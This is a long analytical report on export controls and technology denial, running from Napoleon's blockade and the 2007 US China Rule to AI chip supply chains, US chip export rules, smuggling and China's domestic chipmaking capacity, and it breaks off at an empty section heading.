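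The empire's cotton-spinning capacity grew from 380,000 spindles in 1803 to about 1.4 million in 1812. It grew most along the Channel, where British yarn had become hardest to get, and shrank along the Spanish border. Wool and leather, which France traded less with Britain, did not follow this pattern. The advantage lasted, and each extra spindle a district had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with about three more in 1840 and five or six more in 1887. The state did little to help the industry. Napoleon distrusted its reliance on imported raw cotton and offered a million francs for a machine that would spin flax instead.

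Britain and France put tariffs on each other's cotton goods after the war, so French spinners never went back to open competition at home. Their exports did grow relative to Britain's, which suggests that some could by then compete without protection. The machines were also fairly easy to copy, and they were cheap. An early jenny cost about seven weeks of a spinner's wages.

Britain withheld its machines for decades, but the French industry grew little until the finished yarn stopped arriving. A government might conclude from this that it should sell chips and withhold the machines that make them. Juhász warned against applying her result today, according to the American Economic Association (2017), because multinational firms now move technology and people so easily that countries may catch up faster through trade. Her warning applies less to a country under export controls, which block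 much of this route.

### The 2007 China Rule

The best modern evidence comes from a US Commerce Department rule issued on 19 June 2007. It required American exporters to get a licence to send certain dual-use goods to China if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they stopped selling to any that might have them.

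The draft rule of 2006 covered 77 customs product codes. After public comments, officials dropped 18 of these and kept 59, including jet engines, machine tools and lasers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, used the dropped goods to estimate what would have happened without the rule. They compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 dropped goods and none of the controlled ones. The estimated effect of the rule is

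(change among importers of controlled goods) − (change among importers of dropped goods)

Anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general growth of Chinese patenting, cancels out. The data cover 10,382 importing firms up to 2013. For a separate analysis, the economists identified Chinese manufacturers that supplied these importers with the same kinds of goods.

| Outcome | Share of firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share (percentage points) | Change in amount |
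|---|---|---|---|
| Importers: controlled goods bought from the United States | 27% | −18.2 | −89.5% |
| Importers: controlled goods bought from all countries | 53% | −10.1 | −55.4% |
| Importers: R&D spending | 32% | +3.6 | +49.1% |
| Importers: all patent applications | 12% | +2.8 | +41.3% |
| Importers: applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 | +65.1% |
| Importers: other applications | 12% | +2.9 | +41.6% |
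| Domestic suppliers: applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +4.4 | +361% |

Suppliers in other countries did not fill the gap. One reason may be that officials had considered foreign availability when they decided which goods to drop, so the goods they kept were probably harder to find elsewhere. The importers' research went well beyond replacing what they had lost, and private firms did most of it. The rule also reduced the importers' sales by about 3 per cent and their capital by about 6 per cent relative to the comparison firms.

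The percentages are approximate. The estimated rise in total applications is smaller than the rise in either of its two components, which is arithmetically impossible and results from how the method handles firms with no patents. Liu and colleagues also ran two stricter comparisons. The rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant when they paired each importer with a closely similar firm, and the rise in total patents was no longer significant when they used a method that needs complete records for every firm. The increase in patents related to the controlled goods remained significant in both.

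The suppliers' 361 per cent increase started from almost nothing and amounts to about 0.07 extra patent applications a year per firm, or one a year for every 14 suppliers. Their R&D spending and their other patents did not rise significantly. The study also probably overstates the response. The tax invoices that record who sold to whom begin in 2014, so the economists assumed that suppliers in that year had been suppliers all along. The data would therefore include a firm that developed a good substitute after 2007 and won customers with it, but might miss one that tried and failed.

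### From patents to working products

A patent application describes an invention, but it does not show that a factory can make the product reliably or at an acceptable price, or that customers would choose it over the import. The economists checked whether China's patent office later granted the applications, since Chinese law requires an invention to be new worldwide. Grants rose too, which makes it less likely that the rise in applications came from simple copying. But even a granted patent for a machine-tool bearing does not show how long the bearing would last in use.

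The import and sales figures are better evidence about products. Importers were still buying far fewer controlled goods in 2013, and a firm that had found a good domestic replacement should not have lost sales. The study does not establish whether the research led to lasting productivity gains.

Later work on American sanctions reaches a similar conclusion. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2026) finds that decoupling leads Chinese firms to patent more and earn less, which it calls "reinventing the wheel". Sanctioned firms and their customers do worse, but the sanctioned firms' suppliers become more productive and produce more original inventions. Their higher productivity is better evidence of real progress than patent counts are. If this finding holds up, denial weakens the companies it targets but strengthens those that may eventually replace the foreign seller.

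### Rare earths: buyers who learned to use less

China has also restricted its own exports. In 2009 it mined 98 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets, catalysts and electronics. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent, and in September it halted shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, ranked manufacturing industries by their exposure to rare earths, based on how much they used and how hard the metals were to replace. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 per cent more patents for using rare earths efficiently or doing without them, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points faster a year. In China, where the metals remained plentiful, more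 exposed industries showed no clear change. One Korean firm patented a position sensor without rare-earth magnets, citing the recent price rise.

The buyers adapted mainly by using less, because new supply was slow to arrive. An Australian company's processing plant in Malaysia opened in 2013. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened in 2015, soon closed when its owner went bankrupt, and restarted in 2018. China lifted its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and the surge in patents then faded. China still handles about 90 per cent of rare earth processing, and in April 2025 it restricted exports again. A target that blunts one denial by redesigning its products can therefore still depend on the same supplier when the next denial comes.

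### Satellites and encryption: rivals in friendly countries

American controls on satellites and encryption applied to customers almost everywhere, and the producers who stood to gain were mostly in friendly countries.

In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites back to its munitions list, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Congress had ordered the change after American companies allegedly helped China find out why its rockets had failed. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, which China could launch because it had no American parts. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) repeats an earlier estimate that the rules cost American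 firms $588 million a year in foreign sales.

In *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, Hoffner (2020) disputes most of this account, which became a standard example of controls that backfire. The American share had recovered to 69 per cent by 2013, while the rules were still in force. The industry records revenue at launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites counted in 1996–98 had been ordered under the same strict rules. The collapse of the telecommunications boom bankrupted several American space companies in the early 2000s. Alcatel's satellite first flew on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, too late to explain most of the fall. A State Department investigation later found that the best-selling ITAR-free model had always contained American parts from suppliers who had not obtained licences.

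Hoffner is persuasive about market share, but his evidence does not rule out an effect on foreign firms' plans. In the Commerce Department's survey, 257 American organisations said the controls had encouraged foreign companies to design out or avoid their products. The satellite case is good evidence that customers try to escape American controls, but only weak evidence that they succeeded.

American export controls on encryption depended on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Before 1996 the munitions list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 times as many for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit one. From late 1996 American firms could export 56-bit software if they submitted plans for products with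 a built-in way to recover the key. Foreign competitors could offer strong encryption without that feature.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found that development abroad was continuing and spreading to more countries, with especially fast growth in products for email and private networks. The US government announced simpler export rules three months later and issued them in January 2000. The controls probably helped foreign sellers, but the spread of the internet was also creating demand for encryption everywhere, and a survey of products cannot separate the two causes. Unlike jet engines, encryption software needs little beyond published mathematics and good programmers, so foreign firms could make it whether or not the US restricted exports.

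### China's plans before the controls

The main objection to this argument is that China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States tried to stop it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a 2006 government plan for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and a September 2015 roadmap for chipmaking machines. The roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of certain older types of machine by 2020 and to make their own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines before 2030. The modern controls began only in April 2018, when the United States cut off the telecommunications company ZTE.

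CSIS also collected data on research spending by eight Chinese chip equipment makers. Their spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China came to dominate solar cells and built a strong electric-car industry without American controls on those technologies, and sometimes with American help. Tesla, for example, trained Chinese suppliers that now also sell to its competitors.

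The plan of 2006 may already have been a response to denial, since CSIS itself notes that American policy had restricted China to older chipmaking equipment for decades before 2018. Controls can also affect companies they don't yet cover. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began replacing its American equipment because it had seen what happened to ZTE, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC then. The project occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. CSIS accepts that controls strengthened China's wish to become self-sufficient, but argues that wanting to replace foreign suppliers is different from being able to.

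According to CSIS, the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed Chinese firms but still let them buy American components and hire American experts. The controls of 2022 and 2023 cut off much of that help, and research spending then grew more slowly. Controls like the earlier ones give the target a reason to build its own supply while leaving it access to the foreign parts and expertise it needs to do so. CSIS adds that Chinese firms were stockpiling foreign machines at the same time as the later controls, which may also have reduced orders for domestic ones.

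### Separating cause from haste

When a government decides whether to deny an export, how much denial speeds up the target's own effort matters more than whether denial started it. Suppose a country would make a comparable item in 15 years if it could keep importing, and in 10 years if it could not. Denial would bring its independence forward by five years, and the supplier would lose some sales and influence. Denial would also keep the item from the buyer for ten years. Both sides of the debate can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether denial is worthwhile.

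Nobody can observe the 15 years, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. The China Rule study is useful because both groups of importers operated under the same government and the same 2006 plan. Its weak point is that the plan favoured semiconductors, which fall under electrical machinery, one of the largest customs categories of controlled goods. The study adjusts for tariffs, ownership and market concentration, but not for subsidies aimed at particular products. Data on those subsidies would show whether importers of controlled goods were responding to the cut-off or to state money that was coming anyway. Data on which Chinese machines customers bought when they could still choose a foreign one would help even more.

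Lifting a control also tests whether denial drives substitution, because substitution should slow when sales resume. After the Trump administration approved exports of the H200, a powerful Nvidia AI processor, the Chinese government encouraged firms to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary", according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It was also reportedly planning to cap imports. China might have pursued self-sufficiency even without the controls, or one denial may have been enough to make it distrust every later offer. The rare-earth buyers' patenting, by contrast, fell back in 2015 once the metals were on sale again, perhaps because most of the buyers were private companies with no government telling them to keep paying for an alternative.

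## The AI chip supply chain and the controls on it

Nvidia designs the H200 in California. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates it with Dutch, American and Japanese machines and joins it to memory from South Korea or the United States. Several of these steps are chokepoints, controlled by so few producers that they can cut a buyer off. A buyer refused a leading AI processor is therefore much more likely to go without one than a buyer refused an armed drone was in the 2010s.

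### The steps and the firms

| Step | Leading firms | Position in the market |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens EDA (German-owned) | 74% between them in 2024 |
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom (United States) | Nvidia sold about $102 billion of data-centre computing products in the year to January 2025; AMD sold just over $5 billion of AI processors in 2024 |
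| Contract fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 70%, 7% and 5% in the second quarter of 2025 |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only producer |
| Other machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Tokyo Electron makes about 90% of the machines that coat wafers for lithography |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), Micron (United States), Samsung | 62%, 21% and 17% in the second quarter of 2025 |
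| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (United States) | TSMC does most of it for AI processors |

The market research firm TrendForce estimated the software and fabrication shares, and Counterpoint Research estimated the memory shares. The fabrication figures cover all contract chipmaking, and TSMC's share of the most advanced work is higher.

An H200 has about 80 billion transistors. Engineers use design software to place and wire them and to check the result before manufacturing. The software has to predict how a particular factory's transistors will behave, so its makers work with TSMC for years before a new process opens. A newcomer lacks the data from that work, and few customers will risk a design on an unproven tool when a mistake can delay them by months. This makes the software a chokepoint. The United States restricted its sale to China in May 2025 and lifted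 the restriction about five weeks later during a trade truce.

Nvidia's position depends on its software as much as its chips. Since 2007 programmers have written AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a customer that switches to another processor has to adapt and retest that code. Google avoids this by designing its own processors with Broadcom and writing the software for them, which few companies can afford.

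Chip fabrication takes heavy investment and skill that money alone can't buy. TSMC invested nearly $30 billion in 2024. Its engineers raise the share of working chips by running large numbers of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories print chips, and finding out what went wrong. More orders therefore give TSMC more experience, which helps it win further orders. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories but have struggled to win outside customers. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the generation after the H200, in Arizona in 2025.

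An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, so designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. TSMC packages the stacks with the processor by mounting them on a single slice of silicon that links them. A shortage of this packaging limited Nvidia's output in 2023 and 2024 more than a shortage of processors did.

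### Why one Dutch company makes the EUV machines

A lithography machine shines light through a pattern onto a wafer. The finest line it can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather:

finest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The factor k depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best DUV machines hold water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.27, they print lines about 39 nanometres wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an aperture of 0.33 and k at 0.32, an EUV machine prints lines about 13 nanometres wide.

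Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by striking droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML depends on other specialists for much of this. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and the laser, respectively, and Cymer in San Diego, which ASML bought in 2013, makes the light source.

In the late 1990s an Intel-led consortium paid American national laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and let ASML take part. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, then ASML's main rivals, did not join and eventually gave up on EUV. ASML needed about two decades and more than €6 billion of research before factories used its machines for mass production in 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought shares in ASML in 2012 to help pay for the work. The small market also discourages imitators.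 ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, to a handful of customers, so a commercial rival would have to spend billions to compete for a few dozen orders a year. A government that wanted the machines for its own factories would not need to recover that money through sales.

### What DUV machines can still do

A factory without EUV can print a dense pattern in several passes, each adding lines between the earlier ones. TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way in 2018 (the name is a marketing label, not a measurement). The method can in principle produce the next generation of chips, but each extra pass takes machine time and raises the chance of misalignment.

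Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and a 99 per cent chance of surviving each exposure. With one exposure per layer, 90 per cent of chips survive, and with four, 67 per cent do. Those layers also need up to four times as many passes through the factory's lithography machines. Denying EUV therefore raises the cost of advanced chips and lowers the number a country can make, but sets no firm limit on which chips it can make. ASML also makes most of the best DUV machines, and Nikon is its only competitor.

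### From the Dutch refusal to the American rules

The Wassenaar list has long covered EUV machines, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to export one. The Dutch government granted a licence for a Chinese customer in 2018 and let it lapse in 2019 after American officials lobbied against the sale. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines.

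On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department moved from restricting particular companies to restricting China as a whole. It required licences to export powerful AI processors to China, and to send equipment to Chinese factories that made advanced logic or memory chips. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence, and American engineers left the factories within days.

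The rule measured a processor by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992. The rule applied only to chips that reached 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's transfer rate to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the slower chip in China as the A800. It did the same with the faster H100, which became the H800.

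The department closed this gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the connection test, so any processor scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. To stop buyers from combining many small chips, officials also set limits on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of 2,368 was just below a lower threshold of 2,400.

| Nvidia processor | Score | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
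|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992, slower connection | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800, slower connection | Free to sell | Licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | Not yet on sale | Free to sell until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | Not yet on sale | Licence needed |

Nvidia could tell from each of these limits exactly what it could still sell. A vaguer rule, like the 2007 China Rule, would have been the alternative, but that rule led cautious exporters to drop legitimate customers. Neither approach is clearly better. The precise limits hurt China less in the year before officials revised them, but they spared most of the trade in gaming and industrial chips.

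On 2 December 2024 the department extended its controls to HBM, 24 more types of chipmaking machine and some software, which China would need to make processors itself. It also added 140 entities, mostly Chinese chip factories and toolmakers, to its list of restricted buyers.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, so it can cover chips made by TSMC, a foreign company, even if they never enter the United States. The chip must be the direct product of controlled American software or technology, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also fall within the chip types, buyers or destinations that the rule names.

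If a Chinese company sent TSMC a design for an AI processor above the 2023 limits, TSMC would need a licence from Washington to deliver the processor, although neither company is American. American law would apply because the design was finished in American software and TSMC would make the processor with equipment from Applied Materials, an American company.

The Commerce Department first used the rule on a large scale in 2020, against the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, although Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019. European firms had ignored the pipeline order of 1982, but TSMC could not ignore this rule, because it cannot run an advanced factory without American machines and its government did not ask it to defy the rule.

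The December 2024 version extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines but exempted those from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. It did not exempt machines from South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore.

### The H20 and the H200

The H20 calculated more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory, which matters a great deal for running a trained AI model. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the chip, and that summer the government agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue.

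In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200's score is almost seven times the H20's, and Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s Nvidia Shift Hands Xi an Opening on Security Curbs* (2025) put it at least a generation ahead of China's best chips. In January 2026 the government began to review applications for the H200 one by one, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. The tariff applies to imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

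Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped. Colette Kress, then acting as chief executive, announced the halt in November but gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company left such sales out of its forecast.

The law still allows some chip sales to China. As of early December 2026, exporters need a licence to send China any processor above the 2023 limits. Officials consider the H200 case by case, while administration policy excludes Blackwell and later processors. In late 2025 the administration also suspended a rule barring sales to subsidiaries of restricted companies through November 2026, according to MeriTalk. New American export rules followed on 16 November 2026, a day before Nvidia announced that it had stopped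 selling to China.

### The AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills

Since the president eased these limits by administrative decision, members of Congress have tried to write them into law. Their first attempt, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill (Taipei Times, 2025), but negotiators left it out of the final act that December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited the omission to Nvidia's lobbying.

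That same month Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in the House. His version covered any processor at least as capable as the H20 and required the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries, as it does for arms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced a Senate version in April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, its main provisions would ban exports of the most capable chips to adversaries, require 30 days' notice to Congress before the government licenses other advanced chips, and speed up approval for trusted American companies selling to allies.

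The bill originally proposed a two-year ban. Sponsors had cut it to 18 months by July, when the bill entered the Senate's defence package with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines, according to an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). China's government denounced all three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026).

None of the three had become law by 5 December 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put them in the defence act, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the text could appear within days and that Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than 50 years. The three therefore look likely to pass. The GAIN AI Act never had the support of leaders in both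 chambers.

The ban would matter more than the notices. It would stop a president from approving Blackwell sales for 18 months, whatever he was offered in a trade negotiation. H200 sales could still be licensed, but Congress would have 30 days to object. If the process works as it does for arms sales, the president could veto the objection, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale that way.

### Smuggling

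On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators questioned him about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and about his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given her confidential information. Lawmakers told Reuters in November that the news made the chip bills more likely to pass.

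The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the best evidence comes from prosecutions, resellers' advertisements and gaps in trade data, which each cover only part of the smuggling. Even 10,000 chips are enough to equip a serious research laboratory.

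Smugglers generally sell AI chips through intermediaries in countries where buyers need no licence or face few checks. The Soviet Union's dummy companies used the same route, and buyers now, as then, pay more and go without the manufacturer's repairs. AI chips are harder to police than Soviet-era computers were because they are small for their value and Nvidia sells millions of them.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In one tracking method, a trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Signals cross optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is no more than 100 km from the server. Nvidia already has monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, and announced on 30 November that it would require specialist cloud companies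 outside the United States to use it. Huang conceded in a statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

### Renting computing abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing any. American controls have mainly applied to the shipment of goods, so a data centre operator in Malaysia may lawfully buy Nvidia processors and rent time on them to a customer in China. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $6.8 billion that year on computing outside China, more than it planned to spend on chips in China.

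Tracking devices do not help with remote access, because the chips are where they should be. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies, but cloud companies would have to identify their real customers, and a customer can rent through a subsidiary or broker as easily as it can buy through one. Renting still gives the supplier more control than selling, because the owner of the data centre can end the service the day a government orders it to.

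## How far China can make its own AI chips

A Chinese company that cannot import, smuggle or rent Nvidia's processors can order Huawei's instead. Each processor Huawei delivers lowers p in the refusal model, the chance that a refused buyer goes without. But AI companies order chips by the tens of thousands, so p is better understood here as the share of an order that the buyer cannot replace. If Huawei can fill a tenth of the order, a refusal still denies the buyer the other nine tenths, and p is 0.9.

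Chinese chip production has three thresholds to pass. The first is a working prototype, which shows that engineers can make something once. The second is enough output to meet the most urgent needs of the government and the leading AI laboratories while other customers wait. The third is enough output to export, which would make China a second-tier supplier, able to sell to buyers whom the United States has turned away. China is much further along in some steps of chipmaking than in others.

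### Huawei's processors and their numbers

Huawei's best Ascend AI processor in 2025 was the 910C. The 2026 generation has two versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, which use the same logic chips, but the 950DT has faster memory. The research group Epoch AI calculates that the 950DT does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, and that the two read memory at a similar speed. Nvidia's B300, from the Blackwell generation, is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at the low-precision arithmetic that many AI models use.

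Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 processors in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Measured by arithmetic speed, the 2026 processors equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million processors that year, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the edge of the uncertainty range. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei itself expects to make 1.5 million.

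| Ascend model | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from the Chinese firm CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

On these figures, a third of Huawei's processors, with about two fifths of the computing power, depend on foreign memory. The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung's products, and calls the result speculative.

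Many of the 910C's logic chips were foreign too. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

### Why repeated DUV exposures lower the yield

Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for new logic chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, and its most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest generation, Rubin, fits about 224 million.

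SMIC reaches this density by printing its critical layers in several DUV passes. Three passes can in principle match the 13-nanometre lines of a single EUV exposure. The factory prints every third line, etches the pattern into the wafer, and adds the missing lines in two more rounds, each aligned to within a few nanometres. Alternatively, it can coat the printed lines with a thin film, etch the film away except along their sides, and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed. This method avoids a second alignment but takes more deposition and etching.

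Extra passes cost a large chip more than a small one. If defects fall at random, the share of chips that escape them, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where e is about 2.718, A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Take a chip of 4 square centimetres, the size of each of the two logic chips in an Ascend 950, and suppose that each pass over a critical layer leaves 0.01 defects per square centimetre. Ten critical layers with one EUV pass each leave 0.1 defects per square centimetre, and 67 per cent of the chips work. With three DUV passes per layer the figure is 0.3, and 30 per cent work. A wafer has room for about 140 such chips, so the EUV factory gets about 94 good ones and the DUV factory 42. The DUV factory has also made three times as many passes, so it needs almost seven times as many for each good chip.

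SMIC's yields are not public. To illustrate how chip size affects yield, Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35 per cent for the 950's logic chips and 18 per cent for the 910C's, which are two thirds larger. This is probably why Huawei made the newer processor's chips smaller. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a chip and sell the rest.

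Phones and AI processors compete for SMIC's best production lines. In September 2026 the Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said that China's advanced capacity could not keep up with demand, though it broadly covered Huawei's phones, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). At the yield Epoch AI assumes, one Ascend 950 uses as much wafer area as about 12 phone chips, so making a million Ascend 950s would displace about 12 million phones. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its own Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. It could therefore make more AI processors by selling fewer phones, if it had enough memory for the processors.

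### Chinese memory

Epoch AI considers HBM the tightest limit on Huawei's output. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, before the American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting only 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 30,000 during 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A smaller firm, XMC, makes perhaps a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. Both firms' HBM is about two generations behind that of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

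Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei's output would still be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used no foreign HBM, because Nvidia's chips are also improving. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets about two thirds of CXMT's HBM by then, although other Chinese chip designers want it too.

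Huawei has designed its processors around the HBM shortage. To answer a request, an AI model first reads the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, fetching the model from memory again for each piece. Slower memory is good enough for the 950PR, which handles the reading, so Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which does the writing. This explains how Huawei could nearly double its output in a year without a matching increase in Chinese HBM.

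### Chinese chipmaking machines

Repeated patterning relies most on etching and deposition, and Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC sell machines for these steps. SMIC does not disclose how much of the equipment on its newest production lines comes from these firms.

More is known about the tools for stacking chips, Huawei's intended substitute for EUV. Its method, LogicFolding, joins two layers of transistors face to face. Huawei reports that this raised the transistor density of its 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent, but it does not plan to use the method in an Ascend processor before 2030. Export controls do not cover most of the machines needed to align and bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter, and Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March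 2026. Larger chips are harder to fold because they are more likely to have defects and both layers have to work. At the yield Epoch AI assumes, about half of the stacks made from two phone chips would work, compared with 1 per cent of stacks made from two chips of 800 square millimetres.

Lithography is the weakest part of China's chip supply chain. China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026 and is moving towards limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). The machines are therefore past the prototype stage, but it is not yet clear that China can make enough of them for priority users. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, said that China had announced a machine of this type a few years earlier, but that he had not heard of any factory using it in mass production.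 A machine that prints fine patterns in a demonstration may still align successive exposures too poorly for multiple patterning.

No Chinese EUV machine is close to commercial use. The Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex has shown a prototype of the light source, one part of such a machine. The company claims that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese and that mass production is three to five years away. The prototype reportedly delivers 15 watts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML needed about 250 watts before its machines were ready for volume production, so with the same optics the Chinese source would take roughly 17 times as long to expose each wafer.

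Experts interviewed in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn thought China might be publicising a prototype so far from production to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless, and Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed out that state-funded projects have to show results. Both are reasons to give Chinese factories' shipments more weight than their announcements.

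### What priority users are getting

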